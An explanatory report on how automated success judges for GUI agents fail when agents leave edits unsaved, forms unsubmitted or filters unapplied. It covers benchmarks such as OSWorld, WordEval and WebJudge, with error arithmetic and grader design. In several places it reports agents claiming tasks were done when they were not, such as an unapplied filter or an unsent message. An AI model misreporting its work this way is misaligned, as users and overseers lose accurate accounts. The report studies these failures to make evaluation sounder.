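# How automated success judges for GUI agents go wrong: unsaved edits, answer formats and repeated actions

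## How an automated judge decides whether a GUI agent succeeded

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface. It receives an image of the screen, chooses an action such as clicking, scrolling or typing, and repeats this until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. People give these agents ordinary computer tasks in plain language, such as updating a spreadsheet, changing a phone setting or ordering a book. An automated judge is any procedure that decides, without human review, whether the agent carried out the instruction. Developers use these decisions to score their agents and to train new ones.

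GUI agents have improved quickly. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the leading models on 369 desktop tasks, and the best scored 12.24%. By December 2026, the top models scored 98% on 52 office tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026). They worked in the browser versions of Microsoft's spreadsheet, document and slide programs, using only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. They lost points mostly by misreading the page, and usually reported the work as done anyway. An agent's own report is therefore weak evidence of success, especially when the run has failed.

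Most judges start from the trajectory, the record of one run. The Youtu-Agent Team (2025), in *CUARewardBench*, writes it as

T = {q, o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, (rₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ}

where q is the user's instruction, oᵢ the observation at step i (a single screenshot), rᵢ the agent's written reasoning and aᵢ the action it took. The definition has no term for the contents of a file or a database, and much of what goes wrong in automated judging follows from that gap.

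### One task from instruction to verdict

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) contains 116 tasks for an emulated Android phone. In one of them, the agent must send a given text message to a given number with Simple SMS Messenger. Before each run, the benchmark picks the number and message at random and empties the phone's message database so that no message from an earlier run can match. The agent opens the app, starts a conversation, enters the number, types the text, taps send and declares the task complete.

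AndroidWorld judges each run with a script grader, which is code written for one task. For a text-message task, the script checks the phone's SMS database for a message with the right number and body, and counts the run as a success if it finds one. The script does not use the screen, so rearranging the app's buttons would not affect it.

OSWorld uses scripts to grade agents. A configuration file sets up a virtual machine, and the agent does the task. The evaluation code then prepares the machine for checking (for example, by bringing a window to the front or saving a file), fetches the relevant data and passes it to a checking function. If the task is to remove every cookie Amazon might have saved, the code fetches the browser's cookie data and checks that no entry for amazon.com remains. Designing the evaluation took about two hours per task, and nine computer science students spent roughly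 1,800 hours on the whole benchmark. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Reward Modeling* that scripts also work poorly for open-ended tasks and tasks with several valid solutions.

A model judge is a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images, that receives the instruction and some part of the trajectory and returns a verdict. After a successful run of the text-message task, the last screenshot would normally show the text in the conversation, and the judge would therefore accept the run. The judge needs no task-specific code, so it can also assess tasks in a spreadsheet or on a shopping site. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that phone benchmarks increasingly rely on model judges because hand-written checks are hard to extend to new apps.

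An interactive judge is a model judge that can also inspect the computer or phone as the agent left it. It might reopen the messaging app and scroll to the conversation or, if it has a command line, query the database. Inspection takes time, and Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *VeriCUA* that it can change the state the judge is trying to check.

### Where the evidence lies

Suppose the agent types the message correctly but taps a few pixels beside the send button. It does not detect the miss and reports success. The run leaves traces in six places, and a judge's verdict depends heavily on which of them it can access.

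| Place | What it holds after the missed tap | Script grader | Model judge | Interactive judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | The text, still in the typing box | Sometimes, as a list of interface elements | Yes, in recorded screenshots | Yes, recorded and live |
| Application's memory | The same text, unsent | Only what the interface exposes | Only what a screenshot caught | Only what the live interface exposes |
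| File or database | No sent message, perhaps a draft | Yes, its usual source | No | Yes, with file or command-line access |
| Server | Nothing | If the script's author has access | Only as a page in a screenshot | Through the app or website |
| Log of actions | Typing, then a tap near the button | Seldom | In many designs | Usually |
| Agent's final answer | "I sent the message" | For tasks that pose a question | In some designs | In some designs, as a claim to check |

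Even a grader that checks the database can judge wrongly. Google's Android developer documentation lists separate stores for draft messages, pending outgoing messages and sent messages. A grader that searched all three for the right text would accept an abandoned draft, while one that read only the sent store would reject it. Even a message in the sent store does not prove that the recipient's network delivered it. Rawles and colleagues largely avoid having to check servers by choosing apps that need no login and keep their data on the device. A benchmark of online shops or mail services can't do this, because those services keep their data on servers.

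Cui and colleagues distinguish the surface state, which is what the screen displays, from the latent state, which is everything else, such as file changes, settings and background processes. Some tasks leave their result entirely in the latent state. *CUARewardBench* includes a run in which the agent correctly used the image editor GIMP to compress a picture to under 600 KB. No screenshot showed the file size, so a model judge could not tell whether the agent had succeeded. In other cases the evidence is on the screen but very small. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of desktop test environments, gives the example of an agent that types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. Android can also take a moment to display the effect of an action, so a screenshot taken too early shows the state before it.

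Sometimes it makes sense for a grader to check the screen rather than a database. One AndroidWorld task is to set a timer without starting it, and its grader checks the time displayed. An OSWorld task is to add the addresses of people who have not paid tuition to an email draft. Its grader reads the "To" field from the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements that operating systems provide for screen readers and similar tools. The draft is meant to stay unsent, so it is sensible to check it in the open window.

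The action log and the final answer are weaker evidence because both come from the agent. In *VeriCUA* (a different system from the one of the same name above), Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish attested from asserted evidence. Attested evidence includes file reads, database queries and screenshots taken after the action. Asserted evidence includes the agent's completion message and screenshots from before the action that show only what the agent was about to do. Asserted evidence can show their judge where to look, but it cannot by itself establish that the run met a requirement.

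Tasks that ask a question are the exception. In one AndroidWorld task, for example, the agent only has to answer with the titles of the events on a certain date in a calendar app, and it changes nothing on the phone. The grader works out the expected titles from the calendar data that the benchmark loaded and compares them with the agent's answer.

Model judges also differ among themselves in what they receive. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, compare three that assess web tasks:

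- The WebVoyager evaluator receives the screenshots (only the last ones if there are too many) and the final answer, without the history of actions.
- WebJudge receives the screenshots that it rates most relevant and the full history. It leaves out the final answer, which the agent may have hallucinated.
- The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built, receives the history and the final answer, and selects screenshots separately for each criterion of success.

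So one and the same run can contain decisive evidence for one model judge and none for another.

### Right verdicts and wrong ones

It is easy to confuse an agent's failure with a judge's failure. In the run with the missed tap, the agent failed. If the judge rejects that run, the judge is right, and the run counts as an ordinary agent failure. If the judge accepts it, perhaps because the message text is visible at the bottom of the screen, the judge has also failed, and its verdict is a false success (a false positive).

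If instead the tap worked and sent the message, but the agent then returned to the phone's home screen, a judge that received only the last screenshot might reject the run for lack of evidence. That verdict would be a false failure (a false negative), because the agent completed the task.

To test a judge, researchers compare its verdict with the true outcome, which they mostly get from people who have studied the run. The annotators for *CUARewardBench* checked whether the final state of the computer matched the instruction and whether the agent had caused harmful changes that somebody would need to undo. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. People can disagree about this in borderline cases, such as when the agent books the right table through a different reservation site from the one in the request.

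If we know which runs truly succeeded, we can count the judge's errors. For example, in a set of 100 runs with 40 true successes, a judge might accept 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeded | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Agent failed | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The judge accepts 48 runs, 12 of them wrongly, so the reported success rate is 48% where the true one is 40%. The standard measures all come from the same table:

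- **Precision** is the share of accepted runs that truly succeeded: 36 of 48, or 75%.
- **Recall** is the share of true successes that the judge accepts: 36 of 40, or 90%.
- **Negative predictive value** is the share of rejected runs that truly failed: 48 of 52, or about 92%.
- **Cohen's kappa** measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.

Kappa is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge accepted the same number of runs at random. Here the judge is right in 36 + 48 = 84 runs, so pₒ is 0.84. Chance agreement is 0.48 × 0.40 + 0.52 × 0.60 = 0.504, which gives κ ≈ 0.68. A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The correction is useful because raw agreement can make a worthless judge look good. A judge that rejected every run in this set would be right 60% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

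Precision depends on the agent as well as on the judge. If the same judge evaluates 100 runs by a weaker agent, only 10 of them true successes, it accepts 9 of those and 18 of the 90 failures, so precision drops to 33%. Precision measured on one set of runs may therefore differ greatly from precision on another.

### What the errors do to scores and to training

The judge in the example accepts 20% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, so if an agent's true success rate is p, the judge reports 0.2 + 0.7p, where 0.7 is 1 minus the two error rates. This overstates the success rate of agents whose true rate is below two thirds and understates it for those above. An agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time scores 83%. The gap between any two agents also shrinks to 70% of its real size, though their order stays the same as long as the judge's error rates are the same for both.

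If the judge's two error rates are known, the true success rate can be recovered from the measured one: (0.48 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.4, or 40%. But error rates can differ between agents. An agent that often fails by not pressing the last button will be wrongly marked successful more often than one whose failures are obvious, so the judge can rank agents in the wrong order. In the mobile study, Wang and colleagues tried 30 combinations of judging method and underlying model, and found that the choice could move an agent by up to 13 places in the ranking. A judge's accuracy correlated strongly (0.89) with how faithfully it ranked the agents, but its precision did not correlate with this at all.

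Developers use judges in two ways during training. They may filter trajectories and train a new agent to imitate the accepted ones. With the judge above, a quarter of those examples would be failed attempts. Or they may use the verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning, where an agent attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. *CUARewardBench* prioritises precision and negative predictive value for both uses, on the grounds that more sampling can replace lost examples but cannot fix unreliable rewards.

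In a common form of reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt is compared with the group's average. With a perfect judge, a success receives a reward of 1 and a failure 0. With the judge above, a success receives 0.9 on average and a failure 0.2, so the difference that drives learning falls from 1 to 0.7. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on such noise, derives the general scaling factor, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) treats a vision-based judge as a noisy yes-or-no channel and draws on earlier results showing that, with an estimate of the noise, the true reward can be estimated without bias.

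Experiments suggest that the kind of error a judge makes may matter as well as the number of errors. Wang and colleagues trained the same phone agent with different judges, two of which were equally accurate (88.8%). The agent's best success rate was 42.6% with the judge that had 93.7% precision and 39.9% with the one that had 80.2%. This fits the idea that false successes do more harm than false failures because they directly reward wrong behaviour, but the evidence is thin. On the full set of tasks, the two agents tied at the final checkpoint, and Wang and colleagues call the comparison only suggestive.

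Real judges often make systematic errors, whereas the scaling argument assumes that they err at random among failed runs. If a judge always accepts a document with the right text on the screen, it gives full reward even when the agent never saved the document, and further training does not correct the agent's failure to save.

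## Document edits that were never saved

When a desktop program opens a document, it loads a copy of the file into memory. The agent's edits change that copy, and the program displays the copy on screen. The file on disk stays the same until someone saves, so an agent can make every edit correctly and still leave the file unchanged.

Users see the difference between saved and unsaved edits when the program closes. A bug report to LibreOffice, the free office suite that OSWorld uses for documents, spreadsheets and slides, describes an overnight restart by Windows to install an update. Three open text files went back to their last saved versions, and the user lost hours of writing. Many programs keep recovery copies of open documents, but they store them separately and don't change the document's own file. Browser versions of office programs usually save continuously, so the problem mostly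 affects desktop software.

Suppose a user asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a letter, and the agent sets it without saving. The last screenshot shows the right spacing, so a model judge will probably accept the run. That would be a false success, because if the user then emails the file to a colleague, the colleague will receive the old version.

A judge's instructions can make this error more likely. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 vision-language models as judges, all with the same prompt. For general tasks that don't require a specific output, the prompt tells the judge that "achieving the intended visual state is sufficient for SUCCESS". A judge that follows this rule should accept the letter even if it can tell that the agent never saved it.

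A script grader that reads the saved file reaches the opposite verdict, rejecting the run because it finds single spacing. The rejection would clearly be right if the user had asked the agent to save the letter, but the user only asked for double spacing, and the open document has it.

A judge could reasonably pass or fail an unsaved edit. People who ask for an edit normally want to keep it, and an unsaved edit can be lost at the next restart. But saving overwrites the original, and some users would rather look at the result first. Much depends on whether the user gets back the open document, which they can save with one keystroke, or only the file, which doesn't contain the edit.

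### A grader that presses Save

OSWorld often avoids this dispute because its evaluation saves the document after the agent stops. Xie and colleagues mention that they do this for some files to make the results easier to retrieve. The instructions for saving are in the "postconfig" list in each task's configuration file.

Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, hosts a repackaged set of these task files. One of them is for Writer, LibreOffice's word processor. The user wants the first three words of each sentence on the left and the rest on the right, with space for photos in between, and asks the agent to do this with tab stops. The instruction doesn't mention saving. The setup puts a Word document on the desktop and opens it in Writer. After the agent stops, the evaluation goes through these steps:

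1. It looks for a window whose title exactly matches the document's file name followed by "LibreOffice Writer", and brings it to the front.
2. It waits half a second.
3. It presses Ctrl+S and waits another half second.
4. It fetches the file from its original place on the desktop and compares its tab stops with those in a reference document.

So the grader reads the file from disk, but only after saving it for the agent. A slide task in the same collection also does this. The agent has to bold the text on the first slide, underline the title and set it to 44 points, and the postconfig then saves the presentation.

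The evaluation gives the agent less help when the instruction names a file. In one video task, the user asks for the subtitles in a file called "subtitles.srt". The task's postconfig downloads a reference file and a comparison script but exports nothing, so the agent has to produce the file itself. This division of work is sensible, but a few task files are not enough to show how consistently OSWorld applies it.

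In the tab-stop task, the agent doesn't save its edits, but the postconfig saves the open document before the grader checks it. The tab stops are right, so the run counts as a success. That is fair if the user gets the open document back. But an agent trained on this grader gets the same reward whether or not it saves, so this task doesn't teach it to save.

The postconfig also complicates using OSWorld's verdicts to test a model judge. The agent's trajectory ends before the postconfig begins, so the last screenshot still shows an unsaved document. A judge that notices the missing save and rejects the run will disagree with the script and be marked wrong. An interactive judge could reach either verdict, depending on whether it inspects the file before or after the postconfig saves it.

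**The agent saved under another name or in another format.** Suppose the agent used "Save As" and named the document "letter-final.docx". Writer then shows the new name in the title bar, so the evaluation finds no window with the old title. Even if the evaluation's Ctrl+S reaches Writer, it saves the new file. The grader fetches the original, which has no tab stops, and rejects the run. The same happens if the agent saves a copy in LibreOffice's own ".odt" format.

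This failure is open to dispute because the user never specified a name or format. The agent that saved a copy took more care to preserve its work than the one that never saved, but it does worse here. One could argue, though, that the user expected a change to the existing document and that an unrequested copy is a nuisance.

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the lab revised its OSWorld benchmark after users pointed out about 300 problems. The lab added file formats, exact paths and naming rules to some instructions, so that an agent that ignores a stated file name has clearly failed. In most cases, though, it changed only the graders, to keep new scores comparable with old ones.

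**The agent edited the file by script.** It might open a terminal and change the tab stops with a few lines of Python while the document is open in Writer. When the agent stops, the file on disk is correct, but Writer still shows the old version. The postconfig then brings that window to the front and presses Ctrl+S, which could overwrite the agent's edit.

The outcome depends on the program's version and settings. If Writer doesn't save because its own copy has no unsaved changes, the agent's file survives. If Writer saves its old copy over the new file, it erases the agent's correct edit and the grader fails the run. Writer might also detect that the file has changed and ask what to do. The bug report *many autotests time out while saving temporary documents* describes such a prompt in Apache OpenOffice, a close relative of LibreOffice. The program warns that saving will "overwrite changes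 made by others", and the automated tests timed out because they didn't respond. The tab-stop postconfig doesn't respond to such prompts either, so the file on disk would keep the agent's edit and the run would pass.

The same weakness could affect ordinary runs. When someone saves a Word document, LibreOffice normally shows a prompt about keeping Word's format. The tab-stop postconfig doesn't press a key to confirm this, so it relies on the prompt not appearing, as well as on fixed waiting times. XLANG Lab found that LibreOffice could take a minute to open on its first launch in the cloud, and had to adjust the delays between actions for different types of machine. If a save takes longer than the grader waits, the grader may read the old file and reject a correct edit.

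Automatic saving can also make an accidental edit permanent. If an agent saves the right version and then types a stray character into the document, the saved file is still correct when the agent stops, but the postconfig then saves the document with the stray character in it.

In one task for the image editor GIMP, the user asks for more contrast in a picture called "berries.png". After the run, the postconfig exports the picture for the agent by opening GIMP's export window, typing the name "berries_contrast", confirming twice and waiting five seconds. The grader then checks whether the exported picture has higher contrast than "berries.png" and a similar structure. An agent that adjusts the contrast and stops without saving should pass. But if the agent also exports its edit over "berries.png", as a user might well want, the grader won't detect an increase because both files will have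 the same contrast.

### What a screenshot can reveal

A judge that can't access the file has to look for small signs in the interface that it was saved. Several of these signs are useful, but all of them can mislead.

- Many programs mark unsaved changes beside the file name. GIMP, for example, puts an asterisk in its title bar. However, it treats exporting a PNG and saving a project as different operations, so the asterisk can remain after a correct export. A program can also lose track of changes. Launchpad, a site that tracks bugs in Ubuntu software, records a LibreOffice patch for a fault that could mark a document as unmodified after a key press.
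- LibreOffice changes the save icon in its toolbar when a document has unsaved changes. The icon is small and its design varies, so the difference may disappear when a judge receives a reduced screenshot.
- The title bar normally shows the file name. If the task began with a ".docx" file and the title now ends in ".odt", the agent has saved a copy in another format. The title often leaves out the folder, though, so a copy in the wrong folder may look right.
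- A format dialog shows that someone has started to save. If it is still open in the last screenshot, the program is waiting for an answer and has not finished saving.
- A dialog that asks about saving when a window closes is good evidence of unsaved changes at that moment. The judge still needs to know which button the agent pressed. If no dialog appears, that is weaker evidence that the document was safe. According to an old Apache OpenOffice bug report, the program normally asked about each open document, but not when the Gnome desktop ended the user's session.

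A judge may not receive the screenshot that shows whether the document was saved. The judges in *OSReward* received the last five screenshots, along with the agent's written reasoning and actions. If an agent saves a spreadsheet and then spends ten steps in a browser, none of those five screenshots shows the save. The action log may contain Ctrl+S, but the keystroke doesn't save the document if another window has focus. *OSReward* warns judges in its prompt that some actions in the history may have failed.

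### What the file can reveal

An interactive judge or a script grader can check the file directly. The simplest checks show only that something changed, and more informative checks take more work.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Modification time | A program wrote to the file after the run began | Whether it wrote the right content |
| Hash against the original | If the hashes match, the file is unchanged | Whether a change was the requested one |
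| Parsing the saved file | Which text, values, formulas and styles it contains | Problems that appear only when the program opens it |
| Reopening the file | What the user will probably see next time | Hidden faults, or a recovery copy that the program opens instead |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents. If the file has the same hash before and after the run, the agent's edit is not in it. A different hash does not prove that the edit was saved. Word documents and modern spreadsheets are compressed packages that contain details such as the time of the last save, so saving one without editing it can change the hash.

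Most document graders parse the file, which means they read its contents with code. They can check that a paragraph has double spacing or that cell B4 contains 120. Parsing gives much better evidence than a hash.

Reopening the file comes closest to the user's experience, but the judge must restart the program first. If the document is still open, the program may bring the existing window forward, and the judge will again be looking at the copy in memory. The judge might also open a recovery copy and wrongly conclude that the save had worked. In *Trouble Saving Spreadsheet*, a discussion on the forum of the office suite ONLYOFFICE, a user reports that every attempt to save a file failed with an error. After closing the file, the user found a recovery version in the list of recent documents, and it opened with the changes.

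To check whether the agent saved, the judge has to inspect the file before anything else saves it. After OSWorld's postconfig has pressed Ctrl+S, a new modification time might come from the agent's save or from the postconfig's.

### Testing the grader on an unchanged file

An unsaved edit leaves the original file in place, so an easy way to test any document grader is to check whether it accepts the original.

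Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, ran this test on the graders for the 50 easy tasks in OfficeEditBench, their set of 170 tasks in which an agent edits spreadsheets, presentations and documents. The graders accepted all 50 reference solutions. They rejected all 50 unchanged originals and all 50 files that contained both the correct edit and unrelated damage. In one of the damaged files, both requested changes to a workbook were right, but Wu and Wu had deliberately overwritten a cell on another sheet.

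The damaged files are a useful addition because a judge that only looks for the requested change would accept them. Agents do cause such damage. The coding agent Codex made the requested change in all 50 easy tasks, but the graders rejected eight of its spreadsheets because a hidden sheet had become visible. Wu and Wu don't claim that this made the spreadsheets unusable, and many users might not mind.

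The graders also award partial scores, which are less reassuring. An easy task gives 10 points for a readable file, 10 for its structure, 70 for the requested change and 10 for leaving everything else alone. The damaged files scored 90 on average. By the same weights, an unchanged file that fails the whole of the 70-point part would still earn 30. For most of the hard tasks, the total is

C = 0.8S + 0.2P

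where S is the score for the requested changes and P the score for preserving the rest. An unchanged file has S = 0 and P = 100, so it gets 20 points. This does no harm if only a full pass counts as success. But a developer who used the partial score as a training reward would be paying the agent for work it never saved.

Daytona, a company that provides virtual computers for agents, had to fix four problems in the graders before running OSWorld's Windows tasks. The graders for two Word tasks compared whole documents in a way that accepted the unedited original. An agent could have passed these tasks by doing nothing, or by making an edit, right or wrong, and never saving it.

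Passing the test is only a minimum requirement for a grader. Wu and Wu call their results implementation checks, not estimates of how often the graders are right. The reference solutions and the graders may share the same assumptions, so a grader can accept its own reference and still reject a different but valid edit. One grader rejected a chart because the agent had used the exact approved figure, while the reference had rounded it.

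### Files that were saved but wrong

A judge that has learned to look for a save can make the opposite mistake of treating the save as proof of success. *OSReward* includes two such runs, and human annotators marked both as failures.

In the first case, an agent working in LibreOffice Calc, a spreadsheet program, entered a plausible formula and saved the file. The formula returned zero, although the source data on the screen was not zero. In the second, an agent tried to add images to a drawing in LibreCAD, a technical drawing program. The insertions repeatedly failed, but the final save worked, and the result looked finished to a judge that did not examine the drawing closely.

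In both cases, a new modification time or a changed hash would have strengthened the wrong verdict. The Calc error was visible on screen, and a script could have found it by comparing the cell's value with the expected number. The LibreCAD error is harder to catch because, in a long run, the failed steps may come before the last few screenshots. Sun and colleagues have a category for judge errors of this general kind, in which a problem during the run leaves no trace in the final screens or the agent's closing message.

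Checking only the value can also miss errors. In one OfficeEditBench task, an agent's workbook showed the right numbers but failed two checks on its formulas. The person who ran the agent reported that it had replaced an AVERAGE formula with the formula's result. The workbook was correct when delivered but would have become wrong as soon as someone changed the source data. The Calc run had the opposite problem, a wrong value behind a formula that looked right, so a spreadsheet grader should check both formulas and values.

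Text documents have the same problem. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that types bullet characters in front of some lines instead of creating a list. The page looks almost the same, but Word treats the lines as ordinary paragraphs, so its list commands won't work on them as the user expects. Typed numbers cause more trouble, because inserting an item in the middle does not renumber the rest.

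WordEval contains 642 editing tasks for Microsoft Word. Its grader opens each document in Word and reads the properties of the objects in it, such as whether a paragraph belongs to a list and at which level. It also checks that the agent left certain other parts of the document unchanged.

To test this grader, Park and colleagues asked three people to judge documents that agents had edited. The reviewers worked in Word because an image would not show, for example, whether a footnote was real or just a typed superscript. Of the 258 documents in the final comparison, a majority of reviewers passed 167 and failed 91. The researchers then compared several automatic methods with the reviewers' verdicts. One method converted the agent's document and the reference into images and scored their similarity, with 1 meaning identical.

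| Method | Bad documents accepted (of 91) | Good documents rejected (of 167) |
|---|---|---|
| Object properties in Word | 5 | 28 |
| Image similarity of at least 0.99 | 41 | 27 |
| Image similarity of at least 0.999 | 7 | 46 |
| AI agent with document tools | 11 | 20 |

At the lower threshold, the image comparison accepted almost half of the bad documents. The higher threshold removed most of those errors but rejected many more good documents. One would expect this if some faults barely change the page and some valid edits change it noticeably. The images came from saved files, so these errors come from how the documents were built. A judge that uses live screenshots would make further errors when edits were unsaved.

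Of the four methods, the check on object properties accepted the fewest bad documents, but it rejected about one good document in six. The AI agent, GPT-6 Astra with tools for analysing documents, rejected fewer good documents but accepted more bad ones. Its performance is fairly impressive given that it had no reference document to compare with. The better choice between the two depends on whether accepting bad documents or rejecting good ones does more harm.

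What Word reports about a document can differ from what is in the saved file. In some tasks that asked for a picture effect, Word reported the effect as present, but the saved file lacked an image layer that Word normally writes for it. WordEval's grader therefore checks both Word's objects and the saved file for some commands.

### Which verdict is right

In the table below, "correct" means that the document contains the requested change and that the agent made it properly and damaged nothing else. A page with bullets typed as plain characters is therefore not correct, even if it looks right.

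If the instruction asks for a saved file, success depends on that file. WordEval tells its agents to save their work as "pred.docx" and counts a run without that file as a failure. One agent, which used Gemini 3.8 Flash, produced no document in 41.7% of the tasks. It had a limit of 50 steps and ten minutes per task, so it may have run out of time in some of them, but the user would still have had no document.

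If the instruction doesn't mention saving, the correct verdict depends on whether the user will return to the open program or receive only the file. Benchmark designers should specify which they assume. Judging also takes care when only the file is correct, because the user may see the old version on the screen and save it over the new one.

| On screen | On disk | Instruction asks for a saved file | Instruction does not mention saving |
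|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Success | Success |
| Correct | Not correct | Failure | Success if the user gets the open document back, otherwise failure |
| Not correct | Correct | Success if the file has the requested name, place and format | Success if the user receives the file or knows to reload it |
| Not correct | Not correct | Failure | Failure |

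## Forms, purchases and settings that were never submitted

Many changes on websites and phones take effect only after a commit step, much like saving a file. When someone fills in a contact form, for example, the browser normally keeps the text in the open page until they click Submit, which sends it to the company's server. If an agent skips that click, the last screenshot can show every field filled in correctly even though the company has received nothing.

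Some screens apply a change immediately, while others need a separate step to commit it. An Android phone turns on Wi-Fi as soon as someone taps the switch, but a calendar app usually creates an event only after a tap on Save. An online shop records each item added to the cart but ships nothing until the customer places the order. Some sites refresh filtered results after every tick of a box, and others wait for a click on Apply. OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) lists the hints the company gave its agent for WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-contained copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. One hint is that the shop's reports need a click on "Show Report" after choosing the options.

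A judge has to distinguish settings that take effect immediately from those that must be submitted. A judge that requires a Save button on every screen will reject an agent that correctly turned on Wi-Fi, while one that treats every selected option as active will accept report settings that never produced a report. An Apply or Save button near the changed option is a useful clue, as is whether a list of results changed.

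Agents often fail to submit or apply their changes. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), which introduced the WebJudge evaluator, analysed the errors of OpenAI's Operator agent on live websites. Filtering and sorting errors made up 57.7% of the total, including both wrong filters and filters the agent never applied. A separate category covers skipped steps, such as not clicking Submit on a completed form. WebJudge is instructed to fail a run if a required filter lacks confirmation. Its instructions also say that some tasks require a submission or a display of results, but the model has to work out which ones.

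### A full cart and a missing filter

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges with human annotators on runs from five web benchmarks. In one run from VisualWebArena, the user wanted the agent to buy a cereal. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge reported a purchase.

A cart page shows most of what a judge would look for in a completed order, including the product, quantity and price. A judge that checks only whether the agent found the right cereal would therefore pass the run. But a cart page usually also has a checkout button, which would make no sense after the purchase, so the judge probably had enough evidence to avoid this false success. It needed to check whether an order existed, and nothing on a cart page suggests that one does.

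The second run came from WorkArena++, a set of tasks in business software. The agent never applied the filter that the task required but reported that it had, and the judge accepted the run. An unfiltered list can look much like a filtered one, especially if the first few rows match, so a judge that reads the agent's account before looking at the list may be led to mistake one for the other. Checking the page for the filter before reading the account is safer.

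A missing filter isn't always clearly a failure. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam et al., 2026) presents MiniWeb, a collection of 65 synthetic websites. In one task, the user asks the agent to search a map for coffee, set the minimum rating to 4.0 stars and open the page of Cedar Cup Coffee. A small agent opened the right café but left the rating filter at "Any". MiniWeb requires every step that the task specifies, so the run fails. This is strict, because the user named the café and got its page. But the user also asked for the filter, and would notice that it was missing when they went back to the results.

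The filter matters more if the agent needs it to find the right item. *ProBench*, a benchmark for phone agents by Yang, Wang and colleagues, uses the example of buying the cheapest wireless mouse. An agent that sorts by price and one that picks a mouse at random both end at a purchase confirmation for a wireless mouse. A judge that receives only this screen can't tell the two agents apart, so *ProBench* also checks whether the agent sorted the results.

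Their check could also reject a correct purchase, since an agent might find the cheapest mouse by reading all the prices instead of sorting them. If the judge has the lowest price, it should compare the purchase with that price. In a live shop with changing offers, the lowest price is often unavailable, and checking for sorting is a reasonable substitute.

To check such steps, Yang and colleagues give the judge a written description of each tap. One method takes the description from the smallest clickable element around the tapped point in the accessibility tree. The other has a model compare the screenshots before and after the tap. The judge was correct in 89.7% of cases with the first method and 94.1% with the second. For tasks that can be judged from the last screenshot, the figure was 96.0%.

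### Good runs that look unfinished

Judges also miss steps the agent did take to submit or confirm a change. In a run from *CUARewardBench*, the agent clicked OK in a dialog box, but the judge failed the run because it concluded that the agent had never confirmed the change.

This judge had to infer each action from consecutive screenshots. A click on OK is hard to distinguish from a click on Cancel, because a dialog normally closes after either one. If the setting has no visible effect on the window behind it, the screenshots are the same in both cases. Misread actions of this general kind caused 9 of the 53 judge errors that the Youtu-Agent Team examined. The team recommends marking the position of each click on the screenshot. Another evaluation prompt already did this, which greatly reduced such errors.

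A marker on the OK button shows where the agent clicked, but the program might have been busy or might have rejected the value. If the agent reopens the dialog and the new value is still there, the judge has much better evidence that the program accepted the change.

Other windows cause both kinds of error. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WindowsWorld*, tested agents on 181 tasks in Windows, most of which involve several programs. They used a vision-language model as the judge and compared its verdicts with those of two annotators on 100 tasks. Agreement on the final result was high, with a kappa of 0.83. The disagreements came mainly from what the screenshots did and didn't show:

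- In the false successes, the history of actions suggested that a step had worked, but another window covered the part of the screen that would have shown otherwise.
- In the false failures, the agent did reach the required state, but then minimised the window or switched to another one, so the judge couldn't see the result.

One WindowsWorld task is to crop a logo to a square and email it with the subject "Cropped Logo for Review". Suppose the agent clicks Send, the mail program reports an error, and the agent covers the error with another window. The action log contains a click on Send and the last screenshot shows no problem, so the judge may accept the run even though the email was never sent. If the email does go out and the agent then closes the mail program, the last screenshot may look the same.

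The task also shows how a partial score can hide a missing commit step. WindowsWorld awards an intermediate score for the share of checkpoints that the agent reaches. The four checkpoints in this task are opening the picture, making it square, saving it, and attaching it to an email with the right subject. Sending the email counts only towards the final result, so an agent that prepares everything but never clicks Send can still get the full intermediate score.

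### Tasks in which the agent should not commit

A judge that has learned to look for a click on Submit can go wrong when the user wants the agent to stop before submitting. OpenAI's hints for the WebArena shop tell the agent not to send an email if the task asks for a draft, and to put the text in its last message instead. A sent email would be a failure, however well written, so the judge has to check both the draft and that the agent sent nothing.

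Purchases and registrations raise the question of permission. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, trained web agents to pause at "critical points", where they need the user's approval or missing information before doing something that they can't undo. Two of their examples both concern registration for a Python workshop on March 15th:

- In one, the user gives a name, email address and phone number but doesn't mention submitting. The agent should fill in the form, ask for permission and submit only if the user agrees.
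- In the other, the user adds "Submit when complete". The agent should go through all the pages and submit the form.

If both agents stop at a completed form, their last screenshots may be almost identical, even though only the first agent was right to stop there. To tell them apart, a judge needs the exact wording of the request and any general permission the agent received elsewhere. In its prompt for OSWorld, for instance, OpenAI gives the agent full authority to act and asks it not to seek confirmation. A judge that received only the original task might wrongly credit an agent for stopping to ask.

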